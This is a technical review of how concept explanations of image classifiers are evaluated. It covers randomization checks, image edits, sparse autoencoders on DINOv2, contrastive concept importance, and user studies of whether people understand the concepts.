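Planted letters are much simpler than fur or dirt, so some recent benchmarks use photographs with human labels and test whether a dictionary learned without the labels contains a matching concept. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ran this test on the activations of DINOv3, a large vision network, using the labelled object classes in ADE20K, a collection of scenes. For each class, the researchers looked for the single coefficient that best predicts it.

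PCA and k-means did well on the usual dictionary metrics, but PCA's best match for "toilet" had no obvious meaning. A variant of NMF that allows some negative values found both "toilet" and "person", and sparse autoencoders did best overall. Reconstruction metrics would not have predicted this ranking.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) extends the tests to six image collections, including ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, 47 textures and 7 facial emotions. It uses 50 images per category to pick the one or five most informative concepts, then measures how well they separate that category from all the others. With 1,000 balanced classes, only one image in a thousand belongs to the category being tested, so the benchmark uses the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random guessing would score about 0.001.

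Unlike removal tests, these benchmarks can show that a dictionary has missed something the network represents. But they don't involve a decision, and a network may represent grass clearly yet give it no weight when it classifies a St Bernard.

### Randomizing the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested heatmaps this way, comparing them before and after randomizing the weights. It randomized the layers either cumulatively, until all of them were random, or one at a time, leaving the others intact. For a linear function $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. A method that only outlined the objects in the picture would fail the test, because it would give the same heatmap for any weights.

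*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) compares explanations before and after randomizing only the last layer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.30 for both the gradient and integrated gradients, 0.49 for occlusion, which leaves out one feature at a time, and 0.11 for SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. By this measure, occlusion depended least on what the last layer had learned.

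Those numbers concern scores for input features, but we can infer what would happen to concepts. If the head were randomized while the encoder and images stayed fixed, the activations wouldn't change, so k-means, PCA and NMF would return the same dictionary, apart from differences between runs. The pictures that illustrate "fur" would look just as convincing. For these methods, only the importance scores would change, because the weights $v_i \cdot w$ would be random. FACE's dictionary could also change if its penalty is large enough to have any effect.

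C-μFidelity would correctly stay at 1 throughout for occlusion at the last layer, because the scores accurately describe the random head. A C-μFidelity of 1 is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about the concepts.

According to the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), passing a randomization check is necessary for an explanation to be correct, but not sufficient. An explanation made of pure noise would pass, because two samples of noise are uncorrelated. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that noisy methods can score well for this reason, and that a faithful method may score worse than expected. Randomizing the top layers leaves some statistics of the activations almost unchanged, so a method with little noise will rightly produce somewhat similar explanations before and after. A correlation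 of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much similarity to expect.

### Editing the image

The most direct test changes the picture and runs the whole original network on it. ConEx does a crude version when it blanks out a region. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, make finer changes by building the dictionary from pieces of images in place of activations. They write an image as a weighted sum of a few pieces $d_j$, such as strokes or edges at particular angles, plus a remainder $d_0$:

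$$x = d_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j d_j$$

The effect of piece $j$ is then $f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j)$. The remainder, which the dictionary failed to capture, stays in both inputs, so the comparison starts from the network's real prediction. Schnake and colleagues also use such removals to stop a model from relying on a spurious cue. They argue that deleting the cue from the input keeps it out of the whole network, whereas deleting a direction inside the network may leave other traces of it.

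The drawback is that CRAFT and FACE find concepts like fur or a forehead, which, unlike strokes and edges, have no fixed arrangement of pixels that one could subtract. On handwritten digits, 800 learned strokes rebuilt the images with a mean squared error of 0.017, compared with 0.032 for about 10,000 mathematically defined edge patterns.

For such concepts, someone has to edit the photograph by hand or with an image generator, and the edit can then test an existing explanation. Let $r = a - uV^\top$ be the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, and let primes mark the values after the edit. At the last layer, the change in the logit splits exactly:

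$$f(x') - f(x) = \sum_i (u_i' - u_i)(v_i \cdot w) + (r' - r) \cdot w$$

Suppose an editor turns the gray hair in a portrait brown without changing the face, and the "gray hair" logit falls from 9 to 4. If the "hair" concept accounts for most of the 5-point fall, the result supports both the concept's name and its estimated importance. If a concept called "facial features" accounts for most of the fall, that concept's name is wrong or incomplete. If most of the fall comes from the last term, the dictionary has missed what the network responds to. C-Deletion can't distinguish between these three cases.

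A generator that edits an image to recolour hair may also smooth the skin or leave artefacts, so the comparison needs a control edit, such as replacing one shade of gray with another. A single edit shows only how the network responds to that change in that picture.

In their experiment with captioned pictures, Kim and colleagues also tested each network on pictures without the planted captions, which combined the advantages of planting and editing. ECLAD's benchmark lacks this second step, but it would be simple to erase the letter A from the test images and check whether the predictions change.

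### What each test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| C-Deletion, C-Insertion | Whether a ranking puts the concepts that most affect the rebuilt output first | Whether the dictionary covers the original prediction, or whether the concept names are right |
| C-μFidelity | Whether importance scores predict the effect of removing groups of concepts | The same, and at the last layer a score of 1 follows from algebra |
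| Planted concepts | Whether a method finds a cue whose location is known | Whether the network uses that cue, unless a separate test confirms it, or how the method does on ordinary photographs |
| Human-labelled categories | Whether the dictionary contains a known category | Whether any decision depends on it |
| Randomized network | Whether the explanation depends on what the network learned | Whether the explanation is correct, since noise also passes |
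| Image edits | Whether the original network responds to a visible change | Which property caused the response if the edit changed several, or whether the result holds for other pictures |

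## Does the approach carry over to sparse autoencoders and vision transformers?

The importance formula for the last layer carries over with little change, but the concepts are less reliable. CRAFT, ICE and FACE fit a few dozen concepts to one class at a time using NMF, which needs non-negative activations. Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE only on convolutional networks. Many current vision models are transformers, whose activations can be negative. Researchers often describe these models with dictionaries of thousands of concepts that all classes share, usually learned with sparse autoencoders.

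### A dictionary with a trained encoder

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, treat the sparse autoencoder as another case of the common dictionary-learning problem. It rebuilds an activation as $uV^\top$, just as NMF does. But CRAFT has to solve a small minimization problem to find the coefficients of each new image, while a sparse autoencoder computes them directly with a trained layer:

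$$u = \sigma(aE + e), \qquad \lVert u \rVert_0 \le K$$

Training sets the matrix $E$, the vector $e$ and the concept vectors $V$ together. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values, and $\lVert u \rVert_0$ counts the coefficients that are not zero. A "TopK" autoencoder enforces the limit directly by keeping the $K$ largest coefficients. The standard version instead penalises the size of the coefficients. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its loss as

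$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - uV^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert u \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert u \rVert_1$ is the sum of the coefficients. (A constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction is left out here.) Training also has to fix the length of the concept vectors. Otherwise the autoencoder could double every vector and halve every coefficient, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

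The L1 penalty affects importance scores. Suppose an activation consists of exactly 3 units of one concept vector of length one. The loss is then $(3-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which is smallest at $u = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best coefficient is 2.5. If the class weight for this concept is 2, its contribution is 5 instead of 6, and the difference of 1 becomes part of the fidelity error. TopK autoencoders avoid this shrinkage because they limit only the number of active concepts.

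Sparse autoencoders are attractive mainly because they scale to large datasets. Like other neural networks, they learn from small batches of data, which the usual algorithms for NMF and k-means aren't designed to do. Fel and colleagues trained theirs on activations from DINOv2, a transformer that learned from unlabelled images. They made 50 passes through ImageNet, each supplying over 250 million activations. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately than variants of NMF did.

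### One dictionary per class or one for all

A dictionary fitted to one class is short enough to read, and its concepts are specific to that class. But the "grass" vectors for St Bernards and squirrels come from different images and point in different directions, so they may not represent the same property. If the St Bernard vector adds 2 points to its class's logit and the squirrel vector adds 1, that doesn't mean grass matters twice as much for St Bernards.

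A shared dictionary makes this comparison possible. Concept $i$ has the same vector everywhere, so its average contribution to class $c$ is

$$\bar u_i^{(c)}\,(v_i \cdot w_c)$$

where $\bar u_i^{(c)}$ is its average coefficient on images of that class and $w_c$ holds the class weights. A difference between two classes then has two possible sources. Either the concept is more common in one class or the head gives it more weight there.

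The shared dictionary has to be large because it covers the concepts of every class. A dictionary of 32,000 vectors isn't much bigger than the 25,000 vectors CRAFT would produce by fitting 25 concepts to each of the 1,000 classes. But with a shared dictionary, a reader who asks about one class has to pick the relevant concepts out of thousands.

A large dictionary can also split a property into variants and divide its importance among them. Suppose fur contributes 6 points to the St Bernard logit and a collar contributes 4. If the shared dictionary has separate vectors for long, short and curly fur, which contribute 3, 2 and 1, the collar moves to the top of the ranking even though the logit and the total contribution of fur are unchanged.

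Karvonen and colleagues describe a less obvious problem, called feature absorption. A limit on active concepts rewards an autoencoder for using one concept where two would apply. For example, if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead of "pig" and "mammal", it needs only one active concept to represent a pig. In an image classifier, a "dog" concept might stay at zero for St Bernards because a "St Bernard" concept already covers them. Judging by the importance scores, looking like a dog would then appear to matter for poodles but not for St Bernards. Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption only in language models, so their results don't show how common it is in vision.

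### What changes in a transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes one activation vector, called a token, for each. It usually adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. In each layer, attention updates each token using information from all the others. The version of DINOv2 in the largest study below also has four "registers", which are extra tokens for global information. It produces 261 tokens per image (256 for patches, one class token and four registers), each with 768 numbers.

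These activations can be negative. For the activation $(2,-3)$, the closest plain NMF can get is $(2,0)$, with an error of 3. A variant called semi-NMF keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative entries in the concept vectors. It can rebuild the activation exactly as $(2,1) + (0,-4)$, but the second vector cancels part of the first. Like sparse autoencoders, semi-NMF fits negative values by giving up one of the main arguments for NMF, that concepts only add to each other.

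Researchers must also choose which tokens to describe. *Archetypal SAE* uses the patch tokens of DINOv2, while other papers use only the class token. The choice matters most in early layers, where the class token of DINOv2 contains no information according to *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), so a dictionary fitted to it would have nothing to explain.

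The importance formula has to include both kinds of token. DINOv2's linear classifier receives the class token and the average of the patches side by side, so it has separate weights for each, $w^{\text{cls}}$ and $w^{\text{patch}}$. The rebuilt logit is

$$y = b + \sum_i \Big[\, u_i^{\text{cls}}\,(v_i \cdot w^{\text{cls}}) + \bar u_i^{\text{patch}}\,(v_i \cdot w^{\text{patch}}) \Big]$$

where $\bar u_i^{\text{patch}}$ is the average coefficient over the patches. This is still a plain sum, but the same concept can raise the score through the patches and lower it through the class token, and a single total would hide that.

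### Different concepts from the same data

Fel and colleagues trained each kind of dictionary four times, changing only the random seed. As before, they measured stability by the cosine similarity of paired concept vectors, but here higher values are better. The results below are for DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts and 90% sparsity. $R^2$ is the percentage of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces, and the last column shows how far the concept vectors lie from real activations.

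| | $R^2$ (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) | Distance from data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 83.9 | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5 | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3 | 0.927 | 0.060 |

They suggest that the TopK result roughly means half the concepts survive a new run and half are replaced. An average of 0.54 could also mean that every concept has a counterpart that is only loosely similar. Either way, this is a serious problem for explanations. In one example, the closest match in another run for the second most important "rabbit" concept was only 0.58. A user who looked up the top concepts for "rabbit" would get a different answer depending on the random seed, even though both dictionaries might rebuild the activations equally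 well.

This is the same ambiguity as in NMF, but on a larger scale, because the autoencoder has thousands of vectors in 768 dimensions and therefore far more ways to combine them.

### Tying concept vectors to the data

Fel and colleagues' remedy is to build each concept vector out of real activations. They first use k-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

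$$V^\top = SC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $S$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $SC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. This is the constraint from archetypal analysis. The rows of $\Lambda$ are small corrections, with length at most a chosen limit $\delta$, that let a concept vector move slightly outside the region the centres enclose. Training adjusts $S$, $\Lambda$ and the encoder but leaves $C$ fixed. With the correction, the archetypal autoencoder's $R^2$ is only 0.2 points lower than TopK's, and its stability is 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK.

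The constraint may not account for all of the stability. In the published code outline, $S$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zeros, so each concept vector starts at the cluster centre with the same index. If the four runs shared the same centres, they also started from the same dictionary. Starting a TopK autoencoder from those centres would show how much of the stability comes from the starting point. The archetypal vectors within a dictionary are also more alike, which makes it easier to find a close match in another run. The highest similarity between two of them is 0.973, compared with 0.728 for TopK.

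Stability also isn't evidence that the concepts are right, because a program that always returned the same 2,000 cluster centres would be perfectly stable. Fel and colleagues therefore ran two more tests.

One measure finds the concept vector closest in direction to the classifier's weights for each class, then averages these similarities over all classes. With 32,000 concepts, the average rose from 0.17 for TopK to 0.56 for the relaxed archetypal version on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and from 0.29 to 0.50 on a vision transformer. With only 512 concepts on ConvNeXt, however, the relaxed archetypal version scored 0.12, below TopK's 0.17.

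A higher score makes it more likely that the dictionary covers what the head uses, but a perfect score would not be ideal. If a class depends equally on four perpendicular concepts, such as fur, ears, snout and paws, each has a similarity of only 0.5 with the class direction. A score of 1 would require a concept that represents the whole class, and that concept would explain as little as FACE's top concept for "golf".

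For the other test, they made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They gave each dictionary as many concepts as the set had objects and checked whether, for each object, some concept could indicate its presence. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% with TopK to 94% with the relaxed version and 95% without the correction. The improvement is substantial, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, which makes TopK's 81% weaker than it looks. As with Yeh and colleagues' shapes, however, the researchers knew the right number of concepts in advance.

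### Which concepts DINOv2's linear heads use

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the archetypal method to DINOv2, using a dictionary of 32,000 concepts, about 8 of which are active per token. The dictionary reproduces over 88% of the variation in the activations. Because DINOv2 has no task of its own, researchers attach a separate linear head for each task, and one dictionary can serve all of them. Fel and colleagues scored each concept by multiplying its average coefficient by its weight in the head, and they justify this with the 2023 optimality theorem.

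The theorem concerns the ranking of concepts for one image. Averaged scores give the best order for removing the same concepts from every image to lower the average logit, but they can be misleading about a particular image. A concept that is active in one token out of 1,000, with a coefficient of 50, has the same average coefficient as one with a coefficient of 0.05 in every token. Yet the rare concept may determine the model's output for the few images in which it appears.

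The tasks use different parts of the dictionary:

- Classification into ImageNet's 1,000 classes draws on the widest range of concepts. Fel and colleagues think this probably reflects the number of outputs, so it doesn't show that recognising objects is inherently more complex than the other tasks.
- Segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to an object, relies on edges. All of its 50 most important concepts are active along the outlines of objects.
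- Depth estimation relies on cues that people also use with one eye closed. Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways, for instance by blurring shadows or distorting perspective, and recorded which concepts changed. Three groups emerged, for perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture, although many concepts responded to more than one kind of cue.

The depth experiment is stronger evidence of what the concepts mean than a person's interpretation of example images would be, because it changes the property in question. But it doesn't test whether the depth estimates change as the importance scores predict.

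Hundreds of concepts are active only on registers. They seem to describe the whole image, including its lighting, motion blur and artistic style. In a classifier that uses only the class token and the average patch, these concepts contribute zero at the last layer. They could still have influenced the other tokens through attention in earlier layers, but the last-layer formula doesn't measure this influence.

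### A concept may not be where it is active

For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts is active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They hid random parts of the image, running the network 8,000 times per explanation, and recorded how the concept's activation changed. The animal mattered most, and the concept disappeared without it. A heatmap of the concept's coefficients would not show this dependence and would suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

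Attention connects every patch in a vision transformer to the whole image, so a patch's activation can depend on content outside the patch. This undermines the usual way of naming concepts, which is to look at the patches with the largest coefficients. If those patches show grass around a rabbit, someone would call the concept "grass". The importance score would be correct, but readers would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on grass. Late activations in the convolutional networks of the earlier sections can also depend on content elsewhere in the image, but mainly within a wide area around their position.

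Fel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a kind of logic, "not the object, but the object exists". A simpler possibility is that attention copies information about the animal into the background tokens, which are otherwise of little use for classification. The masking experiment fits both explanations.

The dictionary also contains pairs of vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. Since coefficients can't be negative, the autoencoder needs two concepts to cover both ends of one scale. Any linear head gives the two concepts nearly opposite weights, so if "white shirt" counts for a class and "black shirt" counts against it, one result largely follows from the other.

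Fel and colleagues propose, based on such patterns, that DINOv2's concepts are regions around typical activations instead of directions. A "rabbit" concept would have a point of full strength, and pushing an activation past it along the same line would move it away from anything the network normally produces. Importance scores that multiply a coefficient by a weight would still add up to the logit, but a larger coefficient would not always mean more of the concept. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. It includes the finding that about ten typical activations per image rebuild its tokens as well as the autoencoder does, but those ten are fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images.

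### Good reconstruction is not enough

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by how well a model performs on their reconstructions. They compare the model's loss with the original activations, $H_{\text{orig}}$, with the rebuilt ones, $H^*$, and with zeros in their place, $H_0$:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

The share of loss recovered is a lenient measure of fidelity. *Prisma* (2025), a set of software tools for studying vision models, includes autoencoders for each layer of a DINO model that recover 97.7% to 100.3% of the loss. In the layer with the lowest score, the loss rises by 6%, from 1.885 to 2.006, but the score is still 97.7% because deleting all the activations raises the loss to 7.2. These autoencoders also use about 500 to 1,100 concepts per token, far too many for a person to read.

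*SAEBench* shows that better reconstruction at a given sparsity may not make autoencoders more useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures, including whether single concepts match known categories and whether removing a few concepts removes one property without disturbing others. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, were slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction for a given sparsity, but in the usual range of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures. The benchmark covers only language models, so its ranking of designs may not hold for images. The general problem still applies to images. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited concepts and one active at a time could store every activation as its own concept, which would give a perfect reconstruction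 but explain nothing.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in vision. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three transformers and three image collections, for 27 combinations in total. To score a concept, they divided each image into 16 squares and had a model describe each square. They then gave a language model the descriptions for five images, along with the concept's activations, and had it infer what the concept was and use that to predict the activations for ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

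The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but their average interpretability scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. This score did not correlate strongly with reconstruction, sparsity or the other usual metrics, and neither did a separate measure of whether each concept responds to similar images. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric is sufficient. They acknowledge that a score may be low because the descriptions can omit the detail that a concept responds to. Shuffling the descriptions lowered the score to about zero, so the descriptions do carry some of the relevant information.

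Some of these autoencoders were also unusually poor examples. In the standard version, about half of all concepts were active on each patch, which makes good reconstruction easy and interpretation hard. For two of the networks, the highest similarity between two concept vectors was 0.2111 in all six standard dictionaries, whatever the images. This match suggests that the most similar vectors never moved from their random starting values. The third kind of autoencoder, which picks concepts one at a time and used only 0.8% of them per patch, had the highest interpretability score in six of the nine combinations of network and image collection. It still reproduced at least 89% of the variation.

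## What do the explanations tell people about a model?

A concept explanation of one photograph is a short list of scores. Someone checking a classifier usually wants to know more, such as how it recognises lemons in general or why it confuses them with oranges. Researchers have summarised and compared the scores to answer such questions. A few have also tested whether people learn anything from the explanations.

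### From single images to a class

Earlier concept methods mostly gave each concept one importance score for a whole class. Fel and colleagues point out that this can mislead someone studying a model's mistakes, because the concept that matters most for the class may have played no part in the image the model got wrong. Attribution on the coefficients gives a separate list of scores $\varphi(u)$ for each image, so Fel and colleagues start with single images and build up to the class.

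Two measures show where the classifier loses accuracy. Prevalence is the share of images in which a concept scores highest, and reliability is the classifier's accuracy on those images. Multiplying the two for each concept and adding up the results gives the classifier's accuracy on all the images, because each image has one highest-scoring concept (ignoring ties). If a concept scores highest in 10% of the images and has a reliability of 40%, errors on those images lower the classifier's accuracy by $0.1 \times 0.6$, or 6 percentage points.

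Prevalence counts only the leading concept in each photograph, which discards a lot of information. A concept that comes second in every photograph has a prevalence of zero. The most prevalent concept may also not have the highest average contribution. Suppose peel texture contributes 5, 5, 5 and 1 to the lemon score in four photographs, and a wedge shape contributes 4, 4, 4 and 9. Peel leads in three of the four, so its prevalence is 75%, but the wedge has the higher average contribution, 5.25 against 4.

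The link between a concept and the classifier's reliability is also only a correlation. If the photographs where peel texture matters most are mostly sharp close-ups, the classifier may do well on them because close-ups are easy, whatever it uses to recognise them.

### The strategic cluster graph for lemons

Fel and colleagues plot these results as a "strategic cluster graph", in which each dot is an image and its colour shows the most important concept for that image. UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, arranges the dots by their importance scores. Two images appear close together if the same concepts were important for them, even if their activations differ. The Lens website has these graphs for every ImageNet class.

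The graph for "lemon" has four concepts: the texture of the peel, a wedge shape, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. Peel texture is the most important concept in 90% of the samples. Where the pile is most important, the network classifies only 40% of the images correctly. But this happens in at most 10% of the samples, so these errors lower overall accuracy by at most 6 points, which is less than the pile's low reliability alone would suggest.

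The graph also suggests reasons for particular mistakes. The network labelled an orange "lemon", which Fel and colleagues attribute to the peel texture that the two fruits share. This texture helps the network recognise most lemons, but it raises the lemon score of an orange too. Similarly, the network labelled a cathedral roof "lemon" because of its wedge shape.

Reliability would not necessarily have revealed the mistake with the orange, because accuracy on photographs of lemons shows which lemons the network misses, but not which other objects it mistakes for lemons. Finding those objects requires calculating accuracy over every image that the network labels "lemon".

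### Why "lemon" and not "orange"?

The peel explanation is incomplete, because a texture that lemons and oranges share presumably raises the orange score too. A concept's importance for "lemon" explains why the lemon score is high, but the network outputs the class with the highest score.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore explain the difference between two scores. They choose a target class $a$ and an alternative $b$, called the foil, and apply integrated gradients to the difference between their logits:

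$$M_{a,b}(u) = g_a(uV^\top) - g_b(uV^\top)$$

They cut the network just before the last layer, where the result has a simple form. With class weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, the contrastive importance of concept $i$ is

$$\text{CCI}_i = u_i\,(v_i \cdot w_a) - u_i\,(v_i \cdot w_b)$$

This is the concept's contribution to the target minus its contribution to the foil, with both taken from the same dictionary. A positive result favours the target, and a negative one the foil.

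Take an orange photographed on its tree, with invented numbers and equal biases for the two classes:

| Concept | Amount | Weight for lemon | Weight for orange | Adds to lemon | Adds to orange | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peel texture | 4 | 2 | 1.75 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Green objects on a tree | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Round outline | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | | | | 13 | 11 | +2 |

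Peel texture contributes the most to both classes but has little effect on the choice between them. Without the peel, the lemon score would be 5 and the orange score 4, so the network would still predict "lemon". Without the greenery, the lemon score would be 9 and the orange score 10, so it would predict "orange". An explanation of the lemon score alone would make the peel look responsible for a mistake that depended on the greenery. The real orange may have been a different case, but we can't tell from the lemon scores.

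Visser and colleagues also show the two parts of each difference. The peel has +8 for raising the lemon score and −7 for raising the orange score, so it is evidence for both fruits. The greenery has +4 and −1, so it mainly supports "lemon".

The researchers tested the method on a version of ResNet50, using ten NMF concepts per class. The network often confuses beagles with English foxhounds, and less often with Rhodesian ridgebacks. One concept that was important for "beagle" had much less influence on the choice between beagle and foxhound, and another favoured "foxhound" even though it came from the beagle dictionary. In the comparison with ridgebacks, several beagle concepts raised the beagle score while barely raising the ridgeback score or even lowering it. The researchers suggest that the network has fewer concepts for telling beagles from foxhounds, which may help explain the confusion.

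To check the rankings, they removed the top two concepts for 202 pairs of classes by subtracting the concept directions from the original activation. This moved the difference between the two logits further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The rankings' advantage over ordinary class importance was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. Some advantage was expected, since class importance isn't meant to rank concepts for a pair of classes. The test is still useful because it uses the original activation, so the result doesn't depend on the reconstruction.

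The method has two weaknesses. A dictionary fitted only to beagles may lack a vector for something that only foxhounds have. The reconstruction error also matters more here because the two scores being compared are close. In the invented example, the lemon leads by 2 points, so a missed property that favours the orange by 3 points would reverse the result. Visser and colleagues advise against relying on the exact size of the scores.

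### The smallest set that keeps or changes a prediction

Contrastive scores still rate concepts one at a time. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts one erases. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the prediction while all other concepts stay. Both must be minimal, meaning no smaller part of the set would do.

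In the example of the orange, the greenery alone is a contrastive explanation, because removing it changes the prediction from "lemon" to "orange". It is also an abductive explanation, because it puts "lemon" 3 points ahead on its own, and "lemon" stays ahead whichever other concepts are present. The peel is not enough to keep the prediction, because it puts "lemon" only 1 point ahead on its own, and adding the round outline puts "orange" ahead by 1.

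With a vocabulary of 150 concepts, a strict test of whether one concept is sufficient means trying all $2^{149}$ combinations of the other 149. To avoid this computation, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, a single run with all the other concepts erased is enough. The round outline breaks the assumption, so the shortcut would wrongly accept the peel as sufficient.

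The researchers tested the assumption by taking sets that had passed the shortcut and restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The original prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the group of images, so the abductive explanations are only approximate. The researchers prove that the single-run check correctly defines a minimal contrastive explanation without this assumption.

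This method takes its concepts from words instead of extracting them. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns each word into a vector, and a linear map translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's space and back. The researchers compare three ways of erasing a concept. Their own finds the activation closest to the original whose inner product is zero with the erased concepts and unchanged with all the others.

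Erasing one concept while preserving another can change the activation drastically when the concepts overlap. For example, if the activation is $(3,1)$ and the concept vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, erasing the first concept while preserving the second gives $(0,4)$. This is 4.2 away from the original, while setting the whole activation to zero would move it only 3.2. The method therefore has the same problem with unfamiliar activations as the removal tests.

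Even with the shortcut, the number of sets makes the search slow:

- An exhaustive search limited to sets of one or two concepts took 1.5 to 2 hours for 700 images with the two cheaper erasure methods. A vocabulary of 300 words has 45,150 such sets, so this can require over 31 million checks.
- A guided search, limited to 250 steps per image, took 5 to 10 minutes with the same two methods. With the third method, which needs a new calculation for each combination of erased concepts, it often exceeded the 10-hour limit.
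- Checking whether the sets found for each image also apply to the others took 5 hours on average with the researchers' own erasure method.

An image can have hundreds or thousands of such explanations, but for most groups of images, ten or fewer were enough to cover every image in the group. Some of these would give a person something useful to investigate. Among truck images that a ResNet18 had misclassified, erasing "Civic", presumably the car, changed the prediction in 75%, and erasing "van" changed it in 65%.

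Other explanations are harder to interpret, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the most common for satellite photographs of annual crops. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as a sign that the network relies on spurious cues. But the word vectors may also be inaccurate, and for another network, VGG19, the researchers suspect a problem with the linear maps.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested sufficiency with pictures instead of edited activations. For each of 100 classes, they made 100 images by pasting pieces of the class's four most important ACE concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the classes, including "zebra", the network assigned over 80% of these images to the class the pieces came from. The pieces were enough for those classes even without their usual arrangement, which a ranking of concepts alone would not show.

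### Recognising and naming concepts

Most studies with participants test whether people can see what a concept's example images have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. People answered correctly 99% of the time for 15 sets of ACE concepts and 97% of the time for 15 sets that people had labelled by hand.

In a second test, 30 participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the concept as the more meaningful option 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The examples clearly belonged together, but the pictures did not show whether the classifier responds to faces or to whole people.

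Zhang and colleagues used a harder test to compare factorizations. They divided 157 participants into nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three set-ups. In each of 15 test images, participants matched a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class and rated their confidence. Guessing would give an average score of 20%, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored lower.

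| Accuracy / confidence | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74% / 78% | 66% / 76% | 38% / 78% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% / 69% | 45% / 75% | 40% / 76% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81% / 80% | 79% / 75% | 57% / 61% |

On ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts were about as confident as the other participants but much less accurate, so asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor test of whether they do. Accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary pictures, because the researchers chose each test image from the 10% with the most of the concept.

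For *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues asked 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people to find the odd one out among five image crops. Four crops showed one concept, and the fifth showed a different concept from the same class. Experts were right 70% of the time and the others 61%. When the crops came from sub-concepts, which CRAFT finds by splitting a concept at an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant.

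The number of concepts also affects how well people do. Canizales and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues were most accurate with at most 8 concepts. CRAFT and FACE both use far more, and FACE has had no user study.

None of these tests shows whether the classifier uses the concepts. People in the ACE study recognised 97% of the intruders even in sets of hand-labelled images, which had nothing to do with the classifier's decisions. In the test that Zhang and colleagues call "task prediction", participants matched a region to a concept and did not predict the network's output.

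### Predicting the model's decisions

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with a new image. Fel and colleagues ran such a test in *CRAFT*, using a benchmark that Colin, Fel and colleagues had developed in an earlier study with 1,150 participants. People first see images with the model's predictions and explanations, and try to work out the rules behind the predictions. They then predict the model's decisions on new images. The utility score is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by that of people who trained without explanations. A score above 1 means the explanations helped.

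The benchmark has three tasks. The first is to identify a bias in a model that distinguishes huskies from wolves. The second is to work out how a model classifies leaves, which is difficult for untrained people. The third concerns the complex mistakes of a model that distinguishes kit foxes from red foxes.

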